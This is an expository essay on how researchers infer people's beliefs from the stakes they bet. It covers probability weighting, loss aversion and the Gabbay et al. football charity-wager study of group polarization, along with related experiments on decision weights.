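Whole-dollar stakes make the range a little wider. The fan with a θ of 0.069 rounds any best stake below 50 cents down to zero, so a zero stake is consistent with beliefs from about 0.33 to 0.67. Without probability weighting, rounding would produce a range of only about 0.46 to 0.54. A researcher who records every zero stake as a belief of one half could be wrong by up to 17 percentage points. Asking for a prediction first, as Gabbay and colleagues did, lets the researcher know which side the fan favors. If a fan picks Seattle and then stakes nothing, the belief is probably between 0.5 and 0.67.

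Kothiyal and colleagues found the same problem in scoring rules. A pessimistic person whose belief is near one half does best to report exactly 0.5, because that report pays the same whether or not the event occurs. They solved this by adding a fixed payment if the event occurs. When this payment is large enough, the person earns more if the event occurs, whatever they report, so the weights never switch and each belief leads to a different report.

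That solution doesn't work for a bonus wager at even odds. Suppose the charity gets an extra $14 if Seattle covers. A fan with typical weighting and a belief below 0.64 now stakes the full $7 on Arizona, since that guarantees the charity $14. Every belief from zero to 0.64 leads to the same choice, so the researcher learns even less. An even-odds bet always exchanges a dollar in one outcome for a dollar in the other. With a scoring rule, a person who moves the report further from one half gives up more and more in one outcome for each cent gained in the other, and different people stop at different points.

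Changing the odds works better. If a winning bet pays a profit of m dollars for each dollar staked, the best stake with exponential utility is

w = [ln b + ln m + γ·ln(p/(1 − p))] / (θ(1 + m))

At odds of 2 to 1 on Seattle, the fan with a θ of 0.069 bets on Seattle at any belief above about 0.36. The fan stakes $1.63 at a belief of 0.5 and $2.81 at 0.6, but would not bet at either belief if the odds were even. A researcher who mainly wants to study weak opinions should therefore offer better than even odds, although stakes will then reach the $7 cap at a lower belief.

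### What stakes can identify

To infer a person's belief from a stake, a researcher needs to know how the person weights probabilities as well as their utility function. If a researcher knows that a fan's θ is 0.069 but ignores weighting, they will infer a probability of 0.60 from a $3 stake. This is the fan's decision weight, while the fan's actual belief is 0.78. Scoring rules have the same problem. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a line of research that adjusts the payments, or corrects the reports, when the person's utility function or preference model is known. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* proves that if payments are adjusted for utility alone, people who weight probabilities do best to report their decision weights. Only someone who knows the weighting function can calculate their beliefs from these reports.

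Neth (2019) makes a similar point about Ramsey's method in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*. In risk-weighted expected utility theory, attitudes to risk can affect choices separately from utility, so the betting odds of people who follow it can differ from their probabilities. Neth therefore measures a person's attitude to risk first and uses it to work out the belief.

Measuring b, γ and θ separately would take a lot of work, and bonus wagers at even odds can't do it. Suppose one fan has b = 0.7, γ = 0.6 and θ = 0.069, and another has b = 0.55, γ = 1 and θ = 0.114. The second fan is more pessimistic and more cautious with money, but responds fully to differences in probability. Yet both stake $1.10 at a probability of 0.7 and $3.46 at 0.8, and their stakes match at every other probability too.

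The researcher doesn't need to tell them apart to find out what they believe. Solving the stake formula for the log odds gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (2θ/γ)·w − (ln b)/γ

The three parameters appear only in the ratios θ/γ and (ln b)/γ, which are the same for both fans. The ratio θ/γ sets how much the log odds rise with each extra dollar, and (ln b)/γ sets the belief at which a person starts to bet. A $3 stake therefore implies a probability of 0.78 for either fan. A researcher who wants the separate parameters can estimate them from bets at other odds. At 2 to 1 odds and a probability of 0.7, for example, the first fan stakes $4.10 and the second $2.75.

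The researcher can find the two ratios by running the same task with known chances. Suppose a fan has a $7 bonus to stake on drawing a red ball from a bag of ten balls. The fan stakes $1.10 when seven balls are red and $3.46 when eight are. The log odds rise by 0.54 and the stake rises by $2.36, so the stake grows by about $4.37 for each unit of log odds. At that rate, the stake falls to zero at log odds of 0.59, so the fan starts to bet at a probability of 0.64. If this fan then stakes $3 on Seattle, the log odds of the fan's belief are 0.59 + 3/4.37, or 1.28, which again gives a probability of 0.78.

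Two draws are enough only if the fan is perfectly consistent and can stake exact cents. If stakes had to be in whole dollars, the same fan would stake $1 and $3, and the researcher would infer a belief of 0.80. Using draws with more known chances would reduce such errors and show whether the stakes lie on a straight line when plotted against the log odds, as exponential utility with this weighting function implies.

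Kothiyal and colleagues describe a method that needs no formula. The researcher observes a person's response to an uncertain event, finds a known chance that produces the same response, and takes that chance as the measure of the person's belief. If a fan stakes $3 on Seattle and the same amount on a known chance of 0.78, the fan's belief is 0.78, whatever their utility and weighting functions. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) had already proposed a correction for both risk attitude and weighting in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*. In 2009, Offerman and colleagues published a version for modern theories of choice in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, using known chances in steps of 0.05 so that they could look up almost any response.

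Matching only works where different chances produce different stakes. A fan who stakes nothing on Seattle will also stake nothing on every known chance between 0.36 and 0.64, so the researcher learns only that the fan's belief is somewhere in that range. The same problem occurs when the fan stakes $7.

Matching also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people weight a known chance and a belief of the same size in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people often prefer betting in an area they know well to betting on a chance event they consider equally likely. A football fan with this preference who believes Seattle has a 0.7 chance of winning would stake more on Seattle than on drawing a red ball when seven of the ten balls are red, so the researcher would overestimate the fan's belief. Kothiyal and colleagues accept that theorists disagree about whether to count such differences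 as part of belief or of people's attitudes to uncertainty.

### When the bonus feels like the charity's own money

The weighted formula treats every outcome as a gain, even the $4 left after a fan loses a $3 bet. Gabbay and colleagues defend this by arguing that fans have had no time to get used to the bonus and that any money for charity feels like a gain. But if a fan thinks of the $7 as already belonging to the charity, loss aversion can affect the stake.

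Tversky and Kahneman's experiment shows how much loss aversion can matter. They asked students what prize would make an even chance of losing $50 or winning that prize as attractive as an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. The median answer was $112, so students wanted $62 more in possible winnings to make up for $30 more in possible losses. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to all the given amounts, so that every outcome was a gain. Students now compared an even chance of $20 or a larger prize with an even chance of $50 or $120, and the median answer was $149. They wanted only $29 more in the better outcome to make up for $30 less in the worse one. In a second pair of problems, the extra winnings they wanted for each dollar taken from the worse outcome fell from $2.01 to $1.35. The students received a flat fee and didn't play the bets, but the effect is large.

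In the simplest case, the fan treats the $7 as the starting point, values each dollar won equally, counts each dollar lost λ times as much, and doesn't weight probabilities. Staking w is then worth

p·w − λ(1 − p)·w = w·[p − λ(1 − p)]

The bracket doesn't depend on the stake, so if it is positive, every extra dollar makes the bet better and the fan stakes the full $7. If it is negative, the fan stakes nothing. The stake jumps from nothing to $7 at p = λ/(1 + λ), which is about 0.69 for Tversky and Kahneman's median λ of 2.25. A researcher would learn only whether the fan's belief was above or below that point.

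Tversky and Kahneman's full model leads to the same kind of choice. They found that a gain of x dollars was worth about x^0.88 and that a loss of the same size counted 2.25 times as much. They also estimated separate weighting functions for gains and losses, ω⁺ and ω⁻. In a bet that can bring either a gain or a loss, these weights don't have to add up to 1. Staking w is worth

w^0.88·[ω⁺(p) − 2.25·ω⁻(1 − p)]

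Again, the size of the stake doesn't affect the sign of the bracket. At a probability of 0.79, winning has a weight of 0.60 and losing a weight of 0.27, and 2.25 times 0.27 is also about 0.60. So the fan stakes nothing below 0.79 and the full $7 above it. Curvature in the value of money produced partial stakes under expected utility, but it doesn't here, because the values of gains and losses curve in the same way and keep the same ratio at every stake.

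*Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) describes attitudes to risk by the chance of winning a person needs before accepting a bet. This measure makes the all-or-nothing result easier to understand. In Tversky and Kahneman's model, a fan needs the same 0.79 chance to accept a $1 bet as to accept a $7 bet, so the fan never has a reason to choose $3. Partial stakes are possible if larger bets require a better chance. Anyone who deliberately stakes $3 of a $7 bonus is therefore either treating the bonus as a gain or valuing losses differently from the typical person in that model.

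Loss aversion doesn't have to make the stake all-or-nothing. Suppose the fan has exponential utility, measured from the $7, and multiplies the utility of every loss by λ. If the weight on losing is still 1 − ω(p), the best stake is

w = [ln b − ln λ + γ·ln(p/(1 − p))] / (2θ)

Loss aversion now has exactly the same effect as pessimism. A fan with a λ of 1.43 and a b of 1 stakes the same amounts as one with no loss aversion and a b of 0.7. The researcher can't separate the two using even-odds stakes, but can still recover the belief by using known chances, because loss aversion affects the fan's stakes on red balls too. This requires the fan to think about the bonus in the same way in both tasks. Someone who sees the bonus as new money on the first bet and as the charity's money by the tenth would spoil the comparison, so it would be sensible to mix the football bets with the bets on known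 chances.

Whether fans treat the bonus as a gain is hard to settle by argument. Gabbay and colleagues' point that fans have no time to adapt assumes that people compare outcomes with what they already have. Offerman and Palley (2015), in *Lossed in translation*, suggest that people compare outcomes with what they expect to get, so a payment smaller than expected can feel like a loss even if it leaves them better off than when they arrived. In their model, the expectation depends on the bet and settles at the level where the weighted gains and losses balance. For a bonus wager with linear value and no probability weighting, the model again predicts that people switch from betting nothing to betting everything at a probability of λ/(1 + λ).

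They tested the idea on students in Amsterdam, who reported the probability that a random number would fall in a given range. A standard scoring rule paid between €3 and €15, and a report of 50 percent guaranteed €12. Only one of the 20 ranges had a true chance close to 50 percent, but 39.8 percent of reports were exactly 50 percent. That share rose to 62.2 percent when the true chance was about 45 or 55 percent. For another group, any shortfall below €12 was 3.7 times smaller, and the two shares dropped to 10.1 and 22.8 percent.

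These results make it harder to assume that loss aversion disappears when all payments are positive. Pessimistic weighting could also explain some of the 50 percent reports, since it makes a guaranteed €12 attractive. But typical weighting is probably not enough. With a b of 0.7, dividing the shortfalls by 1.5 should have given people a reason to move away from 50 percent. In a group with that adjustment, 39.3 percent of reports were still exactly 50 percent when the true chance was about 45 or 55 percent, though some students may have liked a round number. The students were playing for their own money, so people betting for a charity may feel losses less. If fans do feel losses, a fan who stakes nothing could hold a much stronger opinion than the weighted formula allows, up to a belief of 0.79 with Tversky and Kahneman's values.

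## The football experiment that used bonus wagers

Gabbay and colleagues collected bonus wagers to study how groups make decisions. Since the 1960s, psychologists have found that people who already lean the same way often become more extreme after talking to each other, an effect called group polarization. In the earliest experiments, discussion led people to choose riskier options. In later ones, it made mock juries more lenient when the evidence was weak and harsher when it was strong. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes the effect as highly reliable over six decades of research, although not every discussion produces it.

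Gabbay and colleagues thought that the curve relating stakes to beliefs could help explain why a group might stake more than its members' original average. The three imaginary investors who want to put $4 million, $5 million and $6 million into a startup will mostly argue about whether it will succeed, so those whose probabilities of success are closest should agree most easily. The investors who favor $5 million and $6 million have probabilities only 0.05 apart, while those who favor $4 million and $5 million are 0.1 apart. The higher pair therefore agrees first, at about $5.5 million, and the third investor then accepts their figure, so the group invests more than its original average of $5 million.

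The argument works only if belief rises more and more slowly as the stake grows. If each extra million meant the same increase in belief, neither pair would have an advantage.

### How the experiment worked

Gabbay and colleagues recruited football fans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept those who scored at least 80 percent on a 19-question test about the National Football League (NFL). Two or three days before each discussion, fans picked a side against the point spread and chose a stake from $0 to $7. The researchers then formed discussion groups of three fans who had picked the same team.

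In high-disagreement groups, one fan had staked nothing and another had staked the full $7. In low-disagreement groups, the highest and lowest stakes were $3 to $5 apart. In both, the third fan's stake was roughly halfway between the other two in dollars. In some groups, all three fans could message each other (a complete network). In others, the highest and lowest bettors could message only the middle one (a chain).

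The three fans in each group learned that they had all picked the same team, and discussed the game by text chat for 20 to 30 minutes. Each then chose a final stake, and this time a real donation depended on it. They could not change teams and did not have to agree on a stake. All three still chose the same stake in 159 of the 198 valid groups, and the main analysis covers only these groups. The fans bet on six games between December 2014 and February 2015.

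For one game, the software mistakenly asked groups that disagreed to vote again. The researchers used the first votes instead, which affected two of that game's 29 groups.

### What happened to the stakes

The table shows the average change in a group's mean stake after discussion.

| Groups | Backing the favorite | Backing the underdog |
|---|---|---|
| All consensus groups | +$1.45 | +$0.19 |
| High disagreement | +$1.84 | +$0.27 |
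| Low disagreement | +$0.92 | +$0.14 |
| Complete network | +$2.10 | +$0.14 |
| Chain | +$1.09 | +$0.25 |

The increases in the favorite column are all statistically significant, unlike any in the underdog column. With only 56 underdog groups, the average change for underdogs could plausibly have been between a fall of about 30 cents and a rise of about 70 cents. The difference between favorites and underdogs is still clear.

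The theory predicts that a group's bet will move further from its members' original average when they disagree more. Suppose three fans stake $2, $4 and $6. If the upper two form a majority and split the difference, the group settles on $5, which is $1 above the average. If the stakes are $1, $4 and $7, the upper two settle on $5.50, which is $1.50 above the average.

The network matters because the middle fan in a chain usually sends each message to both of the others, and so sends each of them about twice as much as they send back. Gabbay and colleagues therefore give the middle fan twice the weight. If the middle fan is at $4 and another fan is at $7, they settle on $5 in a chain, compared with $5.50 in a complete network.

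The two standard explanations of group polarization fit the results from the underdog groups less well. According to persuasive arguments theory, people become more extreme because they hear new arguments for the side they already favor. According to social comparison theory, they move toward whatever their culture admires, which for small bets is usually boldness. Gabbay and colleagues argue that both theories predict larger stakes whichever team a group backs.

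This criticism of persuasive arguments theory is a little unfair. Fans may know more good arguments for the stronger team, in which case a discussion among its supporters would bring out more of them. The theory could also explain the network result, since arguments spread more freely when everyone can talk to everyone. Gabbay and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility, but point out that 20 minutes was probably long enough for arguments to pass along a chain of three people.

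### Answering an easier question

Gabbay and colleagues suggest that the difference between favorites and underdogs arose because fans argued about whether Seattle would win at all, when the bet was on whether it would win by more than 8 points. The first question is easier to discuss.

They based this on *Intuitive Confidence* (Simmons and Nelson, 2006), which found in 13 studies that people pick favorites against the spread more often than underdogs, even though the two are equally likely to pay off. People did this less when they were less confident about who would win the game. *Yale School of Management study explains why* (2006) reports that even printing the questionnaire in a hard-to-read font made people feel less sure and pick more underdogs.

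Other evidence also suggests that people begin by asking who will win. Walker, Turpin and colleagues showed 248 people statistics for anonymous basketball teams (*Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, 2019). Participants picked the favorite against the spread 64.4 percent of the time, and did so more often in games where people were quick to name the likely winner. In real NFL betting, Paul, Weinbach and Wilson found that the percentage bet on the favorite was nearly the same for spread bets as for bets on who would win (*Bettor Habits When Point Spreads and Money lines are Offered*, 2014). This fits the idea that bettors treat the two questions alike, though loyalty to popular teams could produce the same pattern.

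To see how the switch affects a group, suppose a fan thinks Seattle has an even chance of covering the 8-point spread, and so expects Seattle to win by about 8. NFL margins differ from people's expectations with a standard deviation of about 12.8 points, so the fan should give Seattle a 0.73 chance of winning. The table shows this calculation for other stakes, using the mean-variance formula and the best-fitting p_max for the experiment, 0.71.

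| Stake | Chance that the fan's team covers | Seattle's chance of winning, if the fan backs Seattle | Seattle's chance of winning, if the fan backs Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| $3 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| $4 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| $7 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Suppose three fans stake $0, $3 and $7 on Seattle. In dollars, the middle fan is closer to the one who stakes $0. But the fans put the probability of a Seattle win at 0.73, 0.81 and 0.88, so the middle fan's belief is slightly closer to that of the fan who stakes $7. If the middle fan stakes $4 instead, those two are even closer. In both cases, the group should bet more after talking.

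With Arizona, the result depends on how much the middle fan stakes. A middle fan who stakes $3 is closer in belief to the fan who stakes nothing, but one who stakes $4 is closer to the fan who stakes $7. Some underdog groups should therefore bet more and others less. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) explains the small average change in the same way, saying that uncertainty and noise make a moderate majority about as likely as an extreme one.

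The weak point is the assumption by Gabbay and colleagues that fans judge the spread correctly when they choose their first stake, and switch to the easier question of who will win only when they discuss the bet. Simmons and Nelson's results concern the bet itself. Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest* explains that people's first impression of which team to bet on ignores the spread, and that they rarely abandon that impression. If so, a fan may stake $5 because Seattle seems very likely to win, but have hardly any opinion about whether it will win by 9. A researcher who converted that stake into a probability of covering the spread would get a number that the fan never had in mind.

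In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) ran a season-long experiment in which fans bet more than $20,000 on NFL games. The fans tended to bet on favorites even when they knew that the spreads put favorites at a disadvantage, and this bias grew over the season. It disappeared when fans estimated the point difference instead, so a researcher might do better to ask for that estimate and convert it into a probability. For example, a fan who expects Seattle to win by 12 should give it about a 0.62 chance of covering an 8-point spread.

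### How well the experiment tests the curve

Gabbay and colleagues assumed a curve instead of asking the fans for probabilities. They used it to predict which two members of each group would agree, then compared the predicted stakes with the real ones. They chose p_max to give the best fit across 12 averages, one for each combination of team, network and size of disagreement. The remaining errors were no larger than chance would produce if the model were correct.

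Three other models failed the same test. In the first, groups settle on the median stake. In the second, they settle on an average of all three stakes, with more weight given to fans who were more confident about the winner. In the third, the two fans whose stakes are closest in dollars form the majority. The third model's failure is the best evidence that differences in dollars predict poorly which fans will agree.

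But it is weaker evidence for the particular curve relating stake to belief. In the table above, the chance of covering rises by 10 percentage points over the first $3 and by about 7.5 over the last $3, so the curve bends only gently. Switching to the chance of winning adds a second bend that is unrelated to risk aversion, because a bigger expected margin adds little to the chance of winning when a team is already likely to win.

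If the fans followed the Kelly rule, their stakes would rise in a straight line with belief, and stakes of $0, $3 and $7 on Seattle would imply that they gave it chances of 0.73, 0.88 and 1 of winning. The upper two chances would still be closer together than the lower two, so a group backing the favorite could bet more after talking even if the relationship between stake and belief were a straight line. The Kelly rule does badly with the underdog groups because it predicts that high-disagreement groups backing Arizona would bet less. The experiment can therefore provide evidence against some curves. However, testing the curve itself would require changing it while keeping the switch to the easier question, and none of the three failed models did that.

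Rounding also improves the model's fit. Because fans could stake only whole dollars, Gabbay and colleagues round every predicted stake up, on the grounds that people admire risk-taking. In a complete network, a majority that would settle on $5.50 is recorded as settling on $6. The extra 50 cents is large relative to the average increase to be explained, $1.45, and the justification for adding it comes from social comparison theory, one of the rival explanations. Even with rounding, the model predicts too small an increase for favorites in complete networks. It also can't produce a final stake outside the group's original range, although 14.1 percent of low-disagreement groups chose one. New arguments could easily move a group outside its original range.

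The high-disagreement groups, 81 of the 159, each contained a fan who had staked $0 and another who had staked $7, the two stakes that give the least information about belief. The model assigns these fans probabilities of exactly 0.5 and 0.71. But with typical probability weighting, the first fan's probability could be anything up to about 0.64, and the second fan could be almost certain.

The model also gives every fan the same risk aversion. Gabbay and colleagues defend this by reporting almost no correlation (−0.02) between the fans' first stakes and their answers to survey questions about risk. But the correlation could be this low because the questions measured risk tolerance poorly. If fans did differ in risk aversion, some of the differences in their stakes came from caution, and their beliefs may have been closer together or further apart than the model implies.

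In their discussion, Gabbay and colleagues refer to "the capability we demonstrated of inferring subjective probabilities" from wagers. This claim is too strong. The inferred probabilities helped predict what groups would do, but nobody can tell whether those probabilities were accurate without the fans' own. Gabbay and colleagues suggest collecting probabilities in future experiments. It would be best to ask each fan, before any discussion, for the chance of covering the spread and the chance of winning. The answers would show the shape of the curve and which of the two chances the stake reflects.

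### Charity money, the leaderboard and the final stakes

The bonus went to the Wounded Warrior Project, which helps wounded US veterans, because the researchers wanted to avoid appearing to promote sports gambling. Fans received $8 for taking part, or $16 during the playoffs, regardless of how their bets turned out, so a fan who cared little about the charity had little reason to match the stake to their belief. An online leaderboard tracked how much each fan had raised. It probably encouraged people to take the task seriously, but it may also have encouraged large bets, since a fan who stakes $1 a week is unlikely to finish first. Raising money for charity and competing on the leaderboard could each change how much a fan stakes at a given belief, so a value of p_max from this experiment may not apply to people betting for themselves.

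These motives can't easily explain why favorites and underdogs differed, because both kinds of group bet for the same charity under the same rules. They matter more for the size of the increase. The first stakes were hypothetical and the final ones real, and no comparison group of fans chose again without talking. So some of the $1.45 increase could come from the change to real money or from news that arrived between the two choices.

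The sample is also effectively smaller than 159 groups, because only 240 people filled the 477 places and the groups bet on only six games. Groups that shared members or bet on the same game were not fully independent, so the results are probably less statistically significant than reported. Groups with repeat participants increased their stakes less, but the effects of team, disagreement and network remained significant after the researchers controlled for this.

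The final stakes are probably a worse guide to individual beliefs than the first ones. Gabbay and colleagues accept that a fan in the minority may go along with the others just to conform. If two fans agree on $5 and the third joins them to be agreeable, all three stakes imply the same probability, even if the third fan's opinion of Seattle hasn't changed.

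## What experiments with known chances show about weighting and stakes

Gabbay and colleagues never learned what the football fans believed, so they couldn't check the probabilities they inferred from the stakes. When an experiment states the chance of winning, the researcher knows what people should believe. If two people then treat a 75 percent chance differently, the difference probably comes from their attitudes to risk, their decision weights or a mistake.

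### From a choice to a decision weight

Researchers usually measure weighting by finding the sure amount of money that someone values as much as a gamble. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) used sets of 100 imaginary boxes to do this. In one task, 75 boxes held $25 each and the other 25 were empty, and a computer would open one box at random and pay out what was inside. People worked down a list of choices between this gamble and a sure amount that rose by $1 with each row.

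Suppose someone prefers a 0.75 chance of $25 to a sure $14, but prefers a sure $15 to the gamble. The gamble is worth about $14.50 to them. If they value every dollar equally, they give the 0.75 chance a decision weight of 14.50/25, or 0.58. The weighting function with the typical values b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6 gives almost the same number.

This answer alone doesn't show that the person weights probabilities. Someone with square-root utility and no weighting values the gamble at $14.06, so they would also switch between $14 and $15. Gambles with a small chance of winning distinguish the two explanations. A 10 percent chance of $25 is worth 25 cents to the person with square-root utility, but $3.94 to the person with typical weighting. Oprea found that people valued it at more than its average payoff of $2.50, which risk-averse utility can't explain.

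The same people valued a 90 percent chance of $25 at less than its average payoff. They were cautious when a loss was unlikely and took risks when a loss was likely. Tversky and Kahneman called this combination the fourfold pattern, and it is the main evidence for weighting.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman used a more precise version of the list. Their 25 graduate students compared each gamble with seven sure amounts, and then with seven more amounts spaced closely around the point where they had switched. The researchers then fitted a value function and a weighting function to all of each student's answers together.

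### How much the estimates differ

In 1996, George Wu and Richard Gonzalez estimated weighting from choices between pairs of gambles. They raised the chance of winning both gambles by the same amount, one step at a time, and recorded how the share of students choosing the riskier one changed. In 1999, they had ten graduate students each consider 165 gambles and name the sure amount they valued as much as each one. The table shows what each set of estimates implies for a fan with a $7 bonus and a θ of 0.069, the value used earlier for a fan with typical weighting.

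| Estimate | Parameters | Belief at which betting starts | Belief implied by a $3 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 0.61 in the one-parameter function | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Wu and Gonzalez, 1996 | b = 0.84, γ = 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Gonzalez and Wu, 1999 (median) | b = 0.77, γ = 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The inferred belief therefore changes by up to 12 percentage points depending on which study's estimates are used. Differences between people change it much more. Among the ten students in the 1999 study, b ranged from about 0.2 to 1.5 and γ from about 0.15 to 0.93. One student had a b of about 1.5 and a γ of 0.65, and so was optimistic about chances, while another had a b of 0.46 and a γ of 0.39. If both had a θ of 0.069, a $3 stake would imply a belief of 0.50 for the first student and 0.95 for the second.

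That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because it assumes that the two students are equally cautious about money. If the researcher knows that each starts staking the full $7 at a probability of 0.9, a $3 stake implies 0.64 for the first and 0.89 for the second. Some of the spread must also come from error in the estimates. But 25 percentage points is still a big gap, and a researcher who applied the median values to both students would be wrong about each.

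Oprea had far more participants (673). In the main group of 184, losses counted between 1.5 and nearly 2 times as much as gains, less than Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. In the simplest model of loss aversion, a fan with those weights would switch from staking nothing to staking everything at a belief between 0.60 and 0.67, instead of 0.69.

The method of measurement can change the results too. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2001), in *Prospect Theory in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, gave 96 students at the University of New Mexico six gambles, each with a 10, 40 or 80 percent chance of winning or losing $20. In the pricing task, students named the most they would pay to play a gamble or, with losses, to avoid it. A random draw set the actual price, so students had no reason to name a false figure. In the choice task, they chose between the gamble and its average payoff in cash.

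The prices fitted the fourfold pattern very well, but the choices did not and often showed its exact opposite. The difference remained after students saw all twelve of their decisions side by side and had a chance to change them.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a stake using published estimates of weighting. A fan deciding how much of $7 to bet picks an amount from a range, as in pricing, but never states what the bet is worth. Harbaugh and colleagues' results don't show whether the fan's weights would be closer to those from prices or those from choices.

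### Stakes on a coin with a known bias

For *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that it would land heads 60 percent of the time. Players could stake any part of their balance on heads or tails at even odds, and they kept what they had at the end, up to a limit of $250. They learned of the limit only when they placed a bet that could reach it. Most players were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms.

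The average stake was 15 percent of the balance, compared with the Kelly rule's 20 percent. A researcher who didn't know the coin's bias and assumed that players followed the Kelly rule would infer a probability of 0.575 from that average, close to the true value of 0.6.

Individual bets were much less informative. Eighteen players staked their whole balance on a single flip, which would imply certainty under the Kelly rule. Forty-one bet on tails at least once, and 29 of them did so more than five times, as if they thought heads was the less likely side. Yet when asked afterwards, 75 percent of those who answered said they believed the coin had a 60 percent bias.

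Some players doubled their bets after losing. Others placed small, constant bets to avoid running out of money. Both groups sized their bets to suit a plan for the whole half hour, and their opinion of the next flip had little influence. The 13 players who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so just after a run of heads. They may have thought that tails was due, instead of using the probability printed in bold, in which case their bets correctly revealed a mistaken belief.

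These mistakes cost players a lot of money. Haghani and Dewey calculated that a player who always bet the same share of their money, anywhere from 10 to 20 percent, had a 95 percent chance of reaching the limit. Only 21 percent of players reached it, and 28 percent lost everything.

Some stakes that look reckless may have been reasonable for players with money outside the game. *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) calculates the best stakes for such players, assuming logarithmic utility. On the last flip, a player with $25 in the game and $100 elsewhere should stake all $25. Earlier stakes should be smaller, because a player who loses everything can't bet again. With 25 flips to go and a thousand times as much money outside the game as in it, the best first stake is about 66 percent of the money in the game. Outside money can therefore explain large bets on heads, but not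 bets on tails by someone who believes the coin is biased toward heads.

The stakes also fit badly with typical probability weighting, which implies that players should refuse to bet on a 0.6 chance at even odds. One likely reason they bet anyway is that they were judging the game as a whole rather than each flip. The average player made about 119 bets, and 100 flips of this coin have roughly a 97 percent chance of producing more heads than tails, so even someone who underweights 0.6 can find the game very attractive. Players may also have bet because sitting for half an hour without betting would have been dull.

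A fan making a single bonus wager has no losses to chase and no later flips to plan for, so their stake should be less erratic than those in the coin study. But that study is still a reason not to read much into one bet. The average across 61 people was close to a sensible answer, while a single bet picked at random could have implied anything from a belief in tails to certainty about heads. Comparing the average stakes of two large groups is therefore much more reliable than inferring what a particular fan thinks.

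### What causes weighting?

Economists often treat decision weights as part of a person's preferences. On this view, someone who gives a 0.9 chance a weight of 0.72 understands the number but dislikes the remaining risk. Two newer explanations instead attribute the weights to how people process the gamble.

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) suggest in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* that people perceive numbers imprecisely, much as they do brightness or length. Someone who knows their impression of a number is imprecise does best to adjust it toward the numbers they expect. For a simplified example, suppose the chances in an experiment average 0.5, and a person gives two-thirds of the weight to their impression and one-third to that average. They will treat 0.9 as about 0.77 and 0.1 as about 0.23. This looks like probability weighting, although the person only wants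 to earn as much as possible.

Khaw and colleagues tested this by asking 28 people how much they would pay for gambles with prizes of $5.55 to $22.20, or to avoid losses of the same size. In an earlier version of the paper, with 24 people, everyone saw each gamble eight times, mixed in with the others. People gave different answers to the same gamble, as the theory predicts. When the chance of winning stayed the same, people offered a smaller share of the average payoff as the prize grew, whereas prospect theory in its usual form predicts a constant share. Weights measured with $25 prizes may therefore not be right for a $7 bonus.

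Khaw and colleagues also point to experiments in which the fourfold pattern is stronger when people feel unsure what a gamble is worth, and weaker when they can watch several draws first. A fixed preference wouldn't obviously change in either case. Their theory can explain why a fan misjudges a chance, but not, by itself, why the fan stakes only $3 of a $7 bonus. It assumes that people try to maximize their average winnings, so a fan who favors Seattle would stake the full $7. Explaining the smaller bet requires some extra source of caution.

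Oprea proposes that people make systematic mistakes because gambles are complex, meaning that it takes effort to work out what they are worth. To test this, he removed the risk by using a "deterministic mirror", in which people see the same 100 boxes but receive the average of their contents. If 90 boxes hold $25 and the other 10 are empty, the mirror pays $22.50 for certain, so anyone who values it at less is making a mistake.

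People valued mirrors, which involve no risk, in almost the same way as gambles. Across the eight tasks that measured the fourfold pattern, it was about 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in gambles, and loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong. People who showed the patterns most in gambles also tended to show them most in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 percent showed the patterns in gambles but not in mirrors, as a pure preference about risk would predict. University students who were paid five times as much still made mistakes, but smaller ones.

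Several researchers doubted that participants had understood the task. *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* (Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu, 2025) reports that 75 percent of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who got every question right, the median person valued mirrors correctly and gambles as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn adds on the research blog Data Colada that 21 percent of participants, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of $25.

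Simonsohn also explains how confusion could produce the fourfold pattern. Someone who answers at random will usually give a figure near the middle of the scale. That is too high for a 10 percent chance of $25 and too low for a 90 percent chance, so careless answers look just like probability weighting. People who are careless with gambles are probably careless with mirrors too, which could account for the correlation.

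In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as people worked through them. He shows that even people who made no errors valued mirrors wrongly on average, in the direction prospect theory predicts, and argues that the median hides this. About 75 percent of all deviations went in that direction.

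This reply doesn't fully answer Simonsohn's objection. A few careless answers can shift an average a long way without moving the median. If the list of sure amounts runs from $0 to $25, random answers would overvalue a 10 percent chance about nine times in ten, and a 25 percent chance about three times in four, so a 75 percent share is roughly what carelessness would produce. Oprea's results show that mistakes can look like weighting, but they are weaker evidence that mistakes explain most of the weighting in earlier studies, whose participants seem to have been less confused.

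Simple choices between two options should be less vulnerable, since random answers would split evenly between them, but the evidence from such choices conflicts. Data Colada describes a 2025 experiment by George Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Oprea cites a 2023 follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices over mirrors and gambles.

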